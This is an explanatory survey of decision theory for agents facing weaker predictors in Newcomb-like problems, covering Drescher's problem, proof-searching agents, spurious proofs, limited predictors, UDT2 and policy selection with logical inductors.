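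Causal decision theorists reject this standard of fairness. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that they would insist even the ordinary Newcomb problem fails it, because the payoff also depends on the opaque box's contents, which the agent cannot control. One side of the dispute wrote this standard, so it cannot settle the dispute, but it can still distinguish Drescher's predictor from someone who rewards the alphabetical rule. Drescher's predictor awards the million for any method of reasoning that it can recognise as leading to one-boxing.

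### Is two-boxing a mistake?

For a causal decision theorist, Drescher's agent does nothing wrong, because it knows that the opaque box is empty and that taking only that box would leave it with nothing. Schwarz groups such cases with other familiar ones in which irrational agents do better. In his example, a man can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane because the man is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He grants that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He prefers to judge a decision theory by how well it does across many decision problems, however they arose. By that test, the two-boxer does better in Drescher's problem too.

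Neal reaches a similar verdict using a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game show. A predictor called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty. Neal argues that this is no longer Newcomb's problem but in effect the version with transparent boxes, where even many defenders of EDT accept two-boxing. Drescher's agent is in the same position, except that it gets its information by running a program.

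If that is right, one might also condemn the agent that earned the million by not looking. The philosopher John Pollock imagined a predictor that relies on a gene, where you can take a test that shows which variant you have. The test is free in one version and costs $500 in another. Pollock held that you should take both boxes after either result, and concluded that you should also take both without the test. By the same reasoning, an agent that knows it would take both boxes after any simulation should take both without running one. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects this inference. He argues that your choice is evidence about the box only before the test, so choosing before the test and choosing after it are different problems and can rationally have different answers.

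Drescher concluded that the agent would be better off with a different decision theory, under which it would one-box here and the predictor could tell that it would. This criticism has little force against CDT, because its defenders can accept it and recommend cultivating a one-boxing disposition in advance. Schwarz would rather change what agents care about, for instance by giving a potential blackmail victim enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. The same approach would work in Drescher's problem. A CDT agent that would give up more than $1,000 to avoid taking the second box would leave it behind even after running the simulation, and a weak predictor that knew of this preference could easily predict the choice.

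The criticism is much more serious for UDT, because the UDT agent fails by its own standard, which is to choose the policy that is best when judged in advance. That policy is to take one box whatever the simulation shows. The agent misses it because it calculates the forecast before comparing policies, and then compares them as if the forecast would be the same under all of them.

An agent can't fix the problem simply by ignoring every simulation. Suppose the predictor's program leaves the box empty for everyone. An agent that ran the program would learn this and take the $1,000, while an agent that ignored the result would get nothing. The agent needs to use the simulation to learn how the predictor responds to different procedures, without treating the forecast about itself as fixed when it compares those procedures. The responses and the forecast come from the same program, and the agent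 has to distinguish them by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

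## Proof-searching agents with different axioms and computing time

Drescher told his story in words, and several of its steps depend on what the agent and the predictor can work out about each other. Vladimir Slepnev and later Patrick LaVictoire rewrote the story with programs that search for mathematical proofs, so that a reader can check every step. Their versions distinguish how long a party can compute from how much its axioms allow it to prove, two abilities that Drescher's story treats as one.

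### Deciding by proof

Slepnev introduced this kind of agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. The agent and its world are both deterministic programs, and the agent has the source code of both. Let A be the agent's output, 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both, and let U be the payoff in dollars. The agent looks through every proof up to some maximum length for statements of the form

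A = a implies U = u.

It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, the world program runs the agent's program to make the forecast and runs it again to get the choice. The agent can easily prove that A = 1 implies U = 1,000,000 and that A = 2 implies U = 1,000, so it takes one box.

The agent can compare its options because it cannot prove, before choosing, which of them it will reject. In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes one box, A = 2 is false, and it is true that A = 2 implies U = 5,000,000,000. But if the agent had found a proof of that statement, it would have taken both boxes. A = 2 would then have been true, and the proof would have established a false payoff. No such proof exists as long as the axioms don't lead to falsehoods.

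The models use two sets of axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) has basic axioms for addition, multiplication and proof by induction on the natural numbers. Logicians can encode programs as numbers, so PA can also prove what a program returns by working through its run step by step. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC), the standard foundation for most of mathematics, is much stronger. It proves everything that PA proves about numbers, and also that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true.

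PA cannot prove this about itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* presents it, implies that no consistent theory of this kind can prove even its own consistency (that it never proves a contradiction). The lecture notes *Second Incompleteness Theorem* also apply the result to set theory, so proving that ZFC is consistent requires something stronger than ZFC.

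### Slepnev's model

Slepnev's 2011 model gives the agent more time and the predictor better axioms. The agent examines all proofs up to length M, and the predictor examines only those up to a much smaller length N. The predictor has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the opaque box or leaves it empty accordingly. It can reason as follows:

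1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will find a proof that the opaque box holds X dollars, for some X.
2. The agent will therefore prove that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + 1,000.
3. It would take one box only if it also found a proof that one-boxing pays some larger sum. If it acted on that proof, its system could prove that it took one box, and hence that the payoff was both X and the larger sum.
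4. The extra axiom rules out such a contradiction, so the agent will take both boxes.

The argument fits within the predictor's limit and doesn't use the value of X. The predictor forecasts two-boxing and leaves the box empty, so X is zero. The agent simulates all this correctly and collects $1,000, as in Drescher's story.

A commenter on *Example decision theory problem* suggested that the predictor's extra axiom is an unfair advantage, because the agent cannot have a matching one. If each system could prove the other consistent, both would be inconsistent. If the first system contained a contradiction, the second could verify it, and would then contradict itself because it also proves the first consistent. But the first system proves that the second is consistent, so it could prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do.

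So at most one party can prove that the other reasons consistently. Removing the axiom from the predictor wouldn't help the agent either, because the predictor could no longer complete step 4. It would find no proof of the agent's choice and would have to follow its rule for undecided cases.

### LaVictoire's lemma

LaVictoire's two cases differ in which party has the stronger axioms. Both depend on one lemma. Let A() be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that it finishes within T steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

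A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

ZFC proves that PA is sound, meaning that whatever PA proves about numbers is true, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, it does return 1. Conversely, if the program returns 1, PA has a proof of this that lists the program's state after each step until it stops. ZFC can prove that such a list exists without writing it out.

The ZFC proof can be much shorter than the PA proof because it has to mention T but doesn't have to count up to it. If T is a trillion, writing it takes 13 digits, while the PA proof may have to go through a trillion steps. LaVictoire therefore estimates that the length of the ZFC proof is roughly the logarithm of T. A commenter pointed out that the PA proof is even longer than LaVictoire assumed, because each line also has to record the contents of the program's memory. The extra length doesn't affect the results,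 because in both cases the party that reasons in PA has more than enough computing time.

ZFC therefore supplies the kind of abstract reasoning that lets a beginner foresee a grandmaster's checkmate.

### When the agent has the stronger axioms

In the first case, the predictor searches PA proofs of any length until it proves what the agent will do. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent one-boxes, and leaves the box empty if it proves that the agent two-boxes or finds no proof.

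The agent looks only at ZFC proofs up to length N, but goes through them several times. It searches first for a proof that one of its actions pays $1,001,000, then for $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof, and if every search fails it takes both boxes. For large enough N, the agent takes one box:

1. The agent's search is finite, and ZFC has a short proof of an upper limit on its running time. By the lemma, ZFC proves that the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
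2. The predictor fills the box exactly when PA proves that the agent takes one box. ZFC therefore has short proofs that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and that two-boxing pays $1,000.
3. The agent first searches for $1,001,000. If it found a proof that two-boxing pays this much, it would take both boxes. ZFC could then prove that it had done so and, from step 2, that it received only $1,000, which is a contradiction. A proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000 would lead to a similar contradiction. Assuming that ZFC is consistent, this search fails.
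4. The agent then searches for $1,000,000. The same argument excludes a proof that two-boxing pays this sum, but step 2 provides one for one-boxing, so the agent takes one box.
5. The agent has stopped after finitely many steps, so PA can trace its run and prove that it took one box. The predictor finds this proof and fills the box.

The agent receives $1,000,000 for what looks like the right reason. It proves that the forecast will match its choice, without computing the forecast itself, and this is enough to make one-boxing the better option.

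However, this predictor has more computing time than the agent and could simply run the agent's program, so it is not the weaker of the two. The case shows that a proof-searching agent can cooperate with a predictor it can prove reliable, but not what happens when the agent has more time.

### When the predictor has the stronger axioms

The second case exchanges the two methods of reasoning. The predictor now looks at ZFC proofs up to length N, and the agent looks through PA proofs without any limit, trying the four payoffs in the same order as before. The agent now takes both boxes:

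1. The predictor's search is finite, so the lemma applies to the predictor's program. If it fills the box, PA proves that it does, and if it leaves the box empty, PA proves that too. Whatever the forecast, the agent can find out what it is.
2. Suppose the box is full. PA then proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. The agent cannot come across a proof that one-boxing pays this much and act on it, because PA could then prove both that the agent took one box and that doing so paid only $1,000,000. The agent's first search therefore ends with two-boxing.
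3. Suppose instead that the box is empty. PA then proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 and that one-boxing pays $0. If PA also proved that one of these actions paid more, it would prove that the agent doesn't take that action. But from "the agent doesn't take this action" PA can derive that the action pays anything at all, including $1,001,000. The agent's first search would find that proof and the agent would take the action, so PA would contradict itself. Assuming that PA is consistent, the first two searches fail, and the third ends with two-boxing.
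4. The agent takes both boxes in either case. This argument has a short proof in ZFC, which can also prove that PA is consistent. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty.

The agent computes the forecast, sees that the opaque box is empty and collects $1,000. It knows the forecast, but it cannot prove in PA that the predictor's ZFC reasoning is reliable in general.

| Model | Agent's reasoning | Predictor's reasoning | Agent's choice and payoff |
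|---|---|---|---|
| Slepnev | Long search | Short search, with an axiom that the agent's system is consistent | Both boxes, $1,000 |
| LaVictoire, first case | Short search in ZFC | Unlimited search in PA | One box, $1,000,000 |
| LaVictoire, second case | Unlimited search in PA | Short search in ZFC | Both boxes, $1,000 |

The weaker predictor in the second case can reward cooperation. If the agent were replaced with the one-instruction program "return 1", ZFC would prove in a few lines that the program takes one box, so the predictor would fill the box and the program would receive $1,000,000. Under the sensitivity rule, the predictor's sensitivity between the original agent and this program is 1, the highest possible value. The more sophisticated original agent receives $999,000 less because the predictor can tell how it will use its extra time.

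An agent with an unlimited search can never determine by ordinary computing that the search has failed, so strictly the second case needs a halting oracle. A finite version avoids this by making one party's limit much higher than the other's. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, LaVictoire's write-up of an idea of Jessica Taylor's, instead removes time limits altogether. It replaces the short search with an oracle that can settle what ZFC proves. It also adds to PA, as axioms, all true statements of the form "every number has this property", where a program can check the property for any given number. The other party has a more powerful oracle that can settle what this enlarged system, called PA+Π1, proves.

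A slightly different form of the lemma still holds. For any statement built from such "every number" claims with "and", "or" and "not", ZFC proves that the statement's truth is equivalent to its provability in PA+Π1. One direction holds because ZFC can prove that PA+Π1 is sound. The other holds because PA+Π1 has every true "every number" claim as an axiom and can disprove every false one by giving a counterexample. "The agent takes one box" is a statement of this kind, because it depends on which proofs exist.

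The agent's choices are then the same as before. It takes one box when it reasons in ZFC and the predictor has the more powerful oracle, and takes both boxes when the predictor reasons in ZFC and the agent has the more powerful oracle. No real machine could be the agent or the predictor, but this version shows that the outcome doesn't depend on details such as the exact length of a proof.

### A suspicious zero

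A commenter on LaVictoire's cases offered a partial defence of the agent that takes both boxes. PA cannot prove that the predictor's system is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and an agent facing an unreliable predictor arguably should take both boxes. The commenter was still worried that PA proves that one-boxing pays $0 and doesn't prove that it pays $1,000,000. If the agent were merely unsure about the predictor, one would expect it to prove neither.

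The defence also fails to explain the agent's behaviour, because distrust plays no part in its choice. Once the agent has computed the forecast, it takes both boxes, as would an EDT agent that trusted the predictor completely.

The answer $0 is correct if we are evaluating the act, because the box is empty, but badly wrong if we are evaluating the procedure, because a program that reliably took one box would have found it full. Logical implication cannot express this claim about what such a program would have found, because it holds the predictor's output fixed once the agent has proved what that output is.

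One commenter on Slepnev's model drew the problem as a game tree in which the agent chooses a response to each possible forecast. In this tree, always taking one box pays more than always taking both. Doing the opposite of the forecast pays y × $1,001,000, where y is the probability that the predictor fills the box for an agent with that policy, so it beats always taking one box only if y exceeds 1000/1001, or about 99.9%. Another participant objected that the tree leaves out the hard part, and the commenter agreed that it gives the right answer only when some theory explains why that tree represents the problem. A proof-searching agent starts with source code and has to find the tree itself.

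The zero resembles a wider fault in proof-based agents. *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines these as misleadingly low evaluations of an action that an agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling. Slepnev constructed one in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012). The world pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. A helper program supplies the agent with proofs, and the agent follows any valid proof that some action is best. Let X be the statement

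A = 1 implies U = 5, and A ≠ 1 implies U ≤ 5.

If X has a proof, the helper will find it and the agent will take action 1. X will then be true, since its first half is correct and the condition in its second half is false. This reasoning can be carried out within the proof system, so the system proves that if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. X therefore has a valid proof, which leads the agent to take action 1 and get 5 instead of 10.

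A designer could build such an agent by accident. If the world program does a long calculation before paying 10, the straightforward proof that the better action pays 10 becomes long too, while the spurious proof can skip the calculation. An agent that favours short proofs might then find the spurious one first. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) observes that spurious proofs typically begin by simulating the agent, and suggests weighting claims about untaken actions by the length of their proofs. That might discount the zero in LaVictoire's second case, which the agent obtains by simulating the predictor at length, but Slepnev's example shows that a spurious proof can be shorter than the straightforward one.

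Another remedy has the agent defy its own forecasts about itself, as the defiant program does. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the agent first proves a payoff for every action. If the longest of these proofs has length L, the agent then searches up to a far greater length, such as 10^L, for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action. A consistent system can't contain such a proof, because the agent would make its conclusion false. This protects the agent from evaluations that rest on an early proof of what it won't do.

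It doesn't help in LaVictoire's second case, where the zero comes from a proof about the box. It may even hurt the agent when the predictor is weaker. A participant in a later discussion with the researcher Abram Demski noted that an agent that defeats predictions of its own behaviour may also remove the short argument by which others could have predicted it. Here the agent would earn a million dollars if the predictor found that argument.

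### Early enough to be predictable, late enough to trust the predictor

A reader of Slepnev's model asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. Another participant replied that the agent could prove this but couldn't act on it, because its decision rule is to take the action with the highest proven payoff, regardless of where the proof came from.

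Vladimir Nesov suggested that the agent might decide using a small fraction of its computing time, so that the predictor has a chance to work out what it will do. Slepnev thought this promising but didn't know how to make it precise in general. Demski later explained why deciding this early would be difficult for a proof-searching agent.

In Demski's version, the agent reasons in PA. The predictor uses PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, and it fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The predictor has T1 computing steps and the agent has T2, which is far larger. Suppose first that the designer makes the agent stop after T0 steps, far fewer than T1 but enough to find some interesting proofs. The agent can then reason that if it takes one box, there is a short proof that it does, which the predictor will find, so one-boxing pays $1,000,000. The agent only has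 to prove that the predictor will find this particular proof, not that the predictor's axioms are sound. It finds no proof of a higher payoff in time, so it takes one box and gets the $1,000,000.

But a fixed early stop would be a handicap in problems where longer thought is useful. A better agent would decide for itself when to stop. In this problem it would have to conclude that stopping now and taking one box pays $1,000,000, while continuing to think would pay far less. Demski argues that two things must be true at the moment it reaches this conclusion:

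- It must be early enough for the agent to prove that the predictor could still follow a decision made now.
- It must be late enough for the agent to have established that the predictor reaches no false conclusions in its T1 steps. Otherwise the agent cannot rule out that by waiting it would find a full box and collect $1,001,000.

These requirements are in tension. Suppose the predictor can run for a million steps and can predict the agent's decision only if the agent makes it within 100,000 steps. PA can't prove in general that the predictor's stronger axioms are sound, so the agent may have to check the predictor's conclusions one by one. If that takes at least a million steps, then by the time the agent is sure of the predictor, the predictor can no longer foresee its choice.

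These numbers are only an illustration. Demski did not prove that a suitable moment can never exist, but called one very unlikely, citing the bounded form of Löb's theorem, which concerns reasoners with limited resources and which Critch (2016) developed in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. The difficulty arises partly because the agent requires proof. A logical inductor can come to rely on a predictor with stronger axioms before it can prove that those axioms are sound, and Demski thought that such an agent would probably have a moment when it could both trust the predictor and remain predictable.

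## A predictor that can run the agent only for a limited time

A weak predictor can also run the agent's program and give up if the run takes too long, instead of reasoning about the agent in outline. In the limited predictor problem, which dates from a 2012 discussion on the forum LessWrong, the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps. It fills the opaque box if the program takes one box within that time, and leaves it empty if the program takes both boxes or hasn't finished. The agent that actually faces the boxes has no such time limit.

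Wei Dai had posed a particular case in April 2010, soon after Drescher described his own problem. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, a collection of Wei Dai's old mailing-list posts, the predictor runs the agent for 10^100 steps, and the agent then has 10^200 steps to choose.

| What the agent's program does | Opaque box | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box within N steps | Full | $1,000,000 |
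| Takes one box after more than N steps | Empty | $0 |
| Takes both boxes, early or late | Empty | $1,000 |

No agent can win $1,001,000, because the predictor runs the same program as the agent. The predictor's sensitivity is 1 for programs that finish within the time limit and 0 for slower ones, so a one-boxer that takes too long does worse than a two-boxer.

An agent that begins by simulating the predictor always finds an empty box. The predictor runs a copy of the agent, and that copy also begins by simulating the predictor, which takes at least N steps. The copy therefore can't finish in time. The real agent eventually learns that the box is empty and leaves with $1,000.

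Because this predictor creates a copy of the agent, a CDT agent might take one box in case it is the copy. But once it has counted more than N steps, the agent knows it is the original, and CDT then recommends taking both boxes.

The program "return 1", which takes one box without any reasoning, wins the million whenever N is more than a few steps. But it would lose if somebody swapped the labels of the two actions. The participants in the 2012 discussion wanted one program that could read the description of any similar problem and work out what to do within N steps.

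### An agent with a halting oracle

An agent with a halting oracle, which can tell whether any program will ever stop, can also find out whether any statement has a proof. It asks about a program that searches for the proof and stops if it finds one. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes an agent that uses this ability as follows:

1. For each action, it asks whether its axioms prove that it won't take that action. If they do, it takes the action immediately.
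2. For each action, it looks for a payoff that its axioms prove the action would bring.
3. It takes the action with the highest payoff.

With two actions and four conceivable payoffs, the agent needs at most ten questions. Suppose the whole procedure takes at most 500 steps and N is 1,000. The agent's axioms are then enough to prove that the predictor will run the agent to completion, and therefore that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000.

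The first step is the usual protection against misleading proofs. If the axioms also proved that one-boxing pays $42, they would imply that the agent doesn't take one box. The agent would then take one box, making that conclusion false. So if the axioms prove only truths, the agent finds the right payoffs and takes one box.

The same argument works for any N above the agent's running time. However, the predictor has to run the agent's program, including its oracle calls, so it needs the oracle too. The agent finishes quickly only because each oracle call counts as a single step but can replace an unlimited amount of work, an advantage no real machine has.

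### When the limit is a random number

Without an oracle, an agent has to search for its proofs. The search may take longer than N steps, and increasing N doesn't necessarily help.

The difficulty arises when N is algorithmically random, which means roughly that the shortest way to specify it is to write it out. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) similarly defines a sequence as random if it has no description shorter than itself. The number 10^100 is not random, because the expression "10^100" specifies all 101 of its digits. Most long numbers have no such short description, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long numbers. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

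Suppose N is 734,918,205,663, a number with no description shorter than its 40 binary digits. The predictor's program must contain N to stop at the right time, so the program is more than 40 bits long. A proof about the agent's payoffs must quote the program that describes the world, including the predictor, so the proof is even longer.

Suppose the agent tries every string of bits in order of length, checking whether each is a suitable proof. There are 2^40 − 1, or 1,099,511,627,775, strings shorter than 40 bits, and all of them are too short to be one. Even if the agent could check one string per step, it would use up its 734,918,205,663 steps before reaching the first 40-bit string. The predictor would give up and leave the box empty.

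A realistic proof would also have to quote the rest of the world program and reason about it. If that added 1,000 bits, the search would take roughly 2^1000 times as long, a factor of about 10^301. Giving the predictor more time wouldn't close the gap, because each doubling of N adds one bit to the shortest possible proof, which doubles the length of the search.

This result reflects a limitation of exhaustive search, which guesses the text of the predictor's program one bit at a time even though the agent already has that text. An agent that copied the program into its proofs would handle the 40 bits of N in about 40 steps. It would still have to search for the rest of the argument, but if the length of the rest didn't depend on N, a large enough N would give the agent time to finish.

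### An agent that tracks its own running time

An agent that searches exhaustively can still succeed if N is enormous but has a short definition. The successful program extends the agent in *A model of UDT without proof limits*. That agent first finds payoff proofs of length up to L, then searches up to length 10^L to guard against misleading ones.

The extended agent also has a formula, g(L), for the greatest number of steps that both stages could take. It looks for proofs of statements of the form

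if A = a and the agent finishes within g(L) steps, then U = u,

where A is its action and U its payoff. The time condition makes these statements easier to prove. If g(L) is smaller than N, the predictor's code implies that an agent that takes one box within g(L) steps will find the box full. The agent doesn't have to work out separately how long its own search will last. Once it acts on the proof, it has both taken one box and finished in time, so both conditions are true.

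A reader asked whether the time condition was necessary, since the time limit would be implicit in any proof about the payoff. The reply was that the condition allows a short proof, while a proof without it might be too long for the agent to find. The reader agreed that the proof without it was not obviously short.

The agent succeeds whenever N is larger than g(L), but this requirement is very demanding. If the necessary proof is 1,000 bits long, the second stage covers proofs of up to 10^1000 bits, and trying them all takes around 2^(10^1000) steps. The number 2^(2^4000) is larger than that and can be defined in only a dozen characters, so it could serve as N. A random number of the same size would not work, because the proof would have to contain all of its digits.

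Most of this running time comes from the protection against misleading proofs. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* suggested stopping the second stage at length L + 1. Another participant agreed that this should work in practice, and said the larger margin was mainly for reassurance and to make the agent's behaviour easier to prove. If L is 1,000, the shorter search would take about 2 × 10^301 steps, far fewer than before but still too many for any computer. This search would still fail when N is random.

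| Agent | Limit N | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a halting oracle | Above the agent's short running time | One box in time, $1,000,000 |
| Searches proofs exhaustively | Large and algorithmically random | Too slow, opaque box empty |
| Searches exhaustively and tracks its running time | Above g(L), with a short definition | One box in time, $1,000,000 |

In both successful cases the predictor runs the agent's program to the end. Whether a predictor can simulate an agent therefore depends partly on how many steps the agent takes before deciding. A predictor with 10^100 steps cannot simulate an agent with 10^200 steps available if the agent uses them all, but it can easily simulate the same agent if the agent decides after 10^6.

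### Choosing how long to think

The agent that tracks its running time controls both its action and how long it takes to act. In principle, a program could control other facts about itself in the same way, such as how much memory it uses or whether it runs for an even number of steps. The limited predictor problem doesn't require this much control, because giving the same answer earlier never lowers the payoff.

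Wei Dai proposed in January 2011 that an agent should weigh the consequences of both a decision and the time spent making it. In this proposal, called UDT2, the agent has a part that keeps refining its estimates about mathematical questions. At regular intervals, the agent interrupts this part and asks what would happen if the agent turned itself into some other program at that moment. It compares all the programs it could become, including one that keeps thinking until the next interruption, and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff.

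In the limited predictor problem, such an agent would have a reason to stop thinking early. Suppose it already expects one-boxing to win the million and thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor will give up before the next interruption. Thinking until then would cost it about $10,000 on average, so it should continue only if it expects to gain more than that from a better decision.

UDT2 relies on estimates because the agent has to act before it has proved everything relevant. Horvitz and Klein studied a related problem in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, where they used Bayesian analysis to update beliefs about the truth of a mathematical claim while an automated theorem prover was still working on the proof. Wei Dai left open how to formulate UDT2 precisely. The posts include a claim that it solves both Drescher's problem and the version with 10^100 steps, but no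 worked solution. Wei Dai later expressed dissatisfaction with the theory.

### Nesov's suggestion

A predictor that runs the agent's program can predict the agent if the agent stops early enough. Drescher's predictor also has to find an argument about what the agent will do. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Nesov (2012) proposed a way for the agent to decide quickly, which might make such an argument possible.

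In Nesov's version, the predictor forecasts one-boxing only if it proves that the agent will take one box, and otherwise forecasts two-boxing. If the agent proves within its first M steps of reasoning that the predictor forecasts one-boxing, it takes both boxes. Such a proof would mean that the predictor had proved something false, so if both reason soundly, the agent never finds one within those steps. It can still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will have forecast one-boxing, which is enough to show that one-boxing pays $1,000,000.

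Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't simply forecast two-boxing, since the agent threatens to take both boxes. Wei Dai added that if the predictor forecasts one-boxing, a proof of this can follow the predictor's program step by step, and an agent that examines every proof up to a certain length must find it. Nesov replied that the agent decides before it has used enough steps to simulate the predictor. For example, if the simulation takes a million steps and M is 10,000, the agent can act on the conditional without learning the forecast, even if it has a trillion steps available.

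If an agent also defies forecasts about itself, the predictor may no longer have the short proof it needs. A commenter on *A model of UDT without proof limits* answered that a short proof could still exist in the predictor's axioms if they are stronger than the agent's. Nesov's suggestion could therefore still work, but only if the predictor's axioms are strong enough compared with the agent's.

Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting. Nesov answered that it might be good to avoid early unconditional predictions about many kinds of facts, as long as conditional ones remained possible. This suggestion was not a complete decision procedure, and Nesov listed as an open problem a formal proof that both parties would settle on one-boxing.

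### What a quick decision costs

Deciding quickly is harmful when the value of an action depends on a long calculation. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, one action gives a payoff of 10 in one world and 0 in another, depending on the result of a long calculation, while the other action always gives 5. An agent that stops before finishing the calculation can't tell the two worlds apart. If they are equally likely, it averages 5 whichever action it takes. An agent that finishes gets 10 when it is available and 5 when it isn't, averaging 7.5.

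Whether a quick procedure is better overall depends on how often the agent meets each kind of problem. Suppose deciding quickly gains the agent $999,000 against a limited predictor and loses it $100,000 on problems where thinking longer helps. If the agent must use the same time limit for every problem, a short limit is better when more than about one problem in eleven involves a limited predictor.

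In some problems, the agent also does worse if it is predictable. In another problem from Wei Dai's April 2010 post, the predictor puts $1 million in each of a million boxes except the one it expects the agent to choose. The predictor has 10^100 steps and any shortcuts it can find, and the agent has 10^100 + 10^50 steps. An agent that follows a fixed rule and decides after a thousand steps is easy to simulate, so the agent ends up choosing the only empty box. The agent should use its extra time to become hard to predict.

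An agent could adjust its thinking time to the problem, but finding out which problem it faces also takes steps, and these use up some of the limited time for which the predictor can run it. UDT2 eases this conflict because the agent chooses a program early, and that program may do further calculation after the choice. Policy selection develops the same idea by having the agent fix a rule early for how it will use what it calculates later.

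## Agents that settle their policy early or learn it over repeated rounds

An agent that requires proof that a weaker predictor is reliable has trouble deciding while the predictor can still follow its reasoning, because the proof takes so long. An agent that uses probabilities can trust the predictor sooner and then fix a policy before it learns the forecast. If it meets the predictor many times, it can also learn from the results.

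### A market in mathematical statements

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) points out that the dominant theories of rational choice assume an agent can perform every computation relevant to its decision. A logical inductor, described in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), doesn't need this assumption. It is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines those probabilities over time. The statements include claims about the outputs of long-running programs, such as "the predictor's program forecasts one-boxing".

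The algorithm works like a betting market in which the traders are programs. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price serves as the statement's probability. At each stage the algorithm looks at more proofs, adds more traders and sets prices so that no fast trader can keep making money while risking only a fixed sum. If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, a share in "the trillionth digit is 7" will trade at about 10 cents until the market has had time to compute the digit. But if programs of a certain kind always print an even number, some trader will bet on that pattern, and the price will reflect it long before the market can run the programs.

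An inductor can learn to trust axioms stronger than its own in the same way, because their consequences keep turning out to be true. LaVictoire's models had to separate computing time from the strength of the axioms, but for inductors computing time is the only difference that matters. A weaker predictor can be an inductor that runs for fewer stages than the agent's inductor does.

### What an agent learns from random experiments

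*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) describes how an agent can go wrong if it runs an inductor for as long as possible, estimates the payoff of each action on the condition that it takes that action, and chooses the best. A trader with most of the market's money might bet that the better of two actions would have a low payoff if the agent took it. The agent then avoids that action, so the bet is void, and the trader gets its money back and can bet again. The mistake sustains itself, much like the spurious proofs that lead proof-searching agents to choose badly.

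The usual remedy is to make the agent act at random in perhaps one encounter in a hundred, so that somebody loses money on false claims about actions it rarely takes. But these experiments teach the agent to two-box, because a predictor no more powerful than the agent cannot foresee when they will happen. If the agent usually takes one box, it will find the opaque box full when it experiments with taking both, and receive $1,001,000 instead of its usual $1,000,000. If it usually takes both, it will find the opaque box empty when it experiments with taking only that one, and receive nothing instead of its usual $1,000. Either way, two-boxing looks $1,000 better, so the agent drifts towards it and ends up with an empty opaque box.

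A much more powerful predictor would foresee the experiments too. The agent would then find $1,000,000 whenever it tried one-boxing and only $1,000 whenever it tried two-boxing, so it would learn to one-box. Against a weaker predictor, the agent learns the wrong policy because its experiments only show what happens when it one-boxes unexpectedly, and the $1,000,000 is there only if the predictor expects it to one-box.

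### Choosing a policy before computing the forecast

Demski's answer was to experiment with whole policies and to choose between them early. Demski's *Predictable Exploration* (2017) sketched the idea, and Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, developed it about five weeks later. An agent that can afford n stages of logical induction proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the inductor for only f(n) stages, where f(n) is far smaller than n.
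2. It uses the probabilities at that stage to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action. The agent chooses the policy p with the highest value of E(U | policy = p), its expected payoff if it follows p.
3. It runs the inductor for the full n stages, gives the results to the chosen policy and does what the policy prescribes.

Demski suggests, for example, f(n) = log n. If n is 1,000,000 and the logarithm is to base 2, f(n) is about 20. Suppose the predictor is an inductor that runs for g(n) = 1,000 stages, and the agent's beliefs are already sensible by stage 20.

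At stage 20 the agent doesn't know the forecast, because the predictor needs 1,000 stages to produce it, but the agent may have learned how such predictors respond to policies. It expects about $1,000,000 from "take one box whatever I later find out" and about $1,000 from "work out the forecast, then take whatever pays most", so it chooses the first. The predictor has time to repeat these 20 stages, sees which policy the agent chose, and fills the box. During its remaining 999,980 stages, the agent discovers that the box is full, but it follows its policy and takes one box.

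The agent still experiments, using a pseudo-random source that the market cannot predict at stage 20 but can at stage 1,000. The predictor can therefore predict when the agent will try a one-boxing policy, and it fills the box in those cases. This gives the agent evidence about predictable one-boxing that random actions could not supply.

| Stage at which the agent chooses its policy | What it knows by then | What the predictor can do | Likely result |
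|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost nothing | Repeat the choice | Whatever policy the crude early beliefs favour |
| 20 | How predictors respond to policies, but not the forecast | Repeat the choice | One box, $1,000,000 |
| 5,000 | The forecast | Foresee that the agent will act on the forecast | Both boxes, $1,000 |

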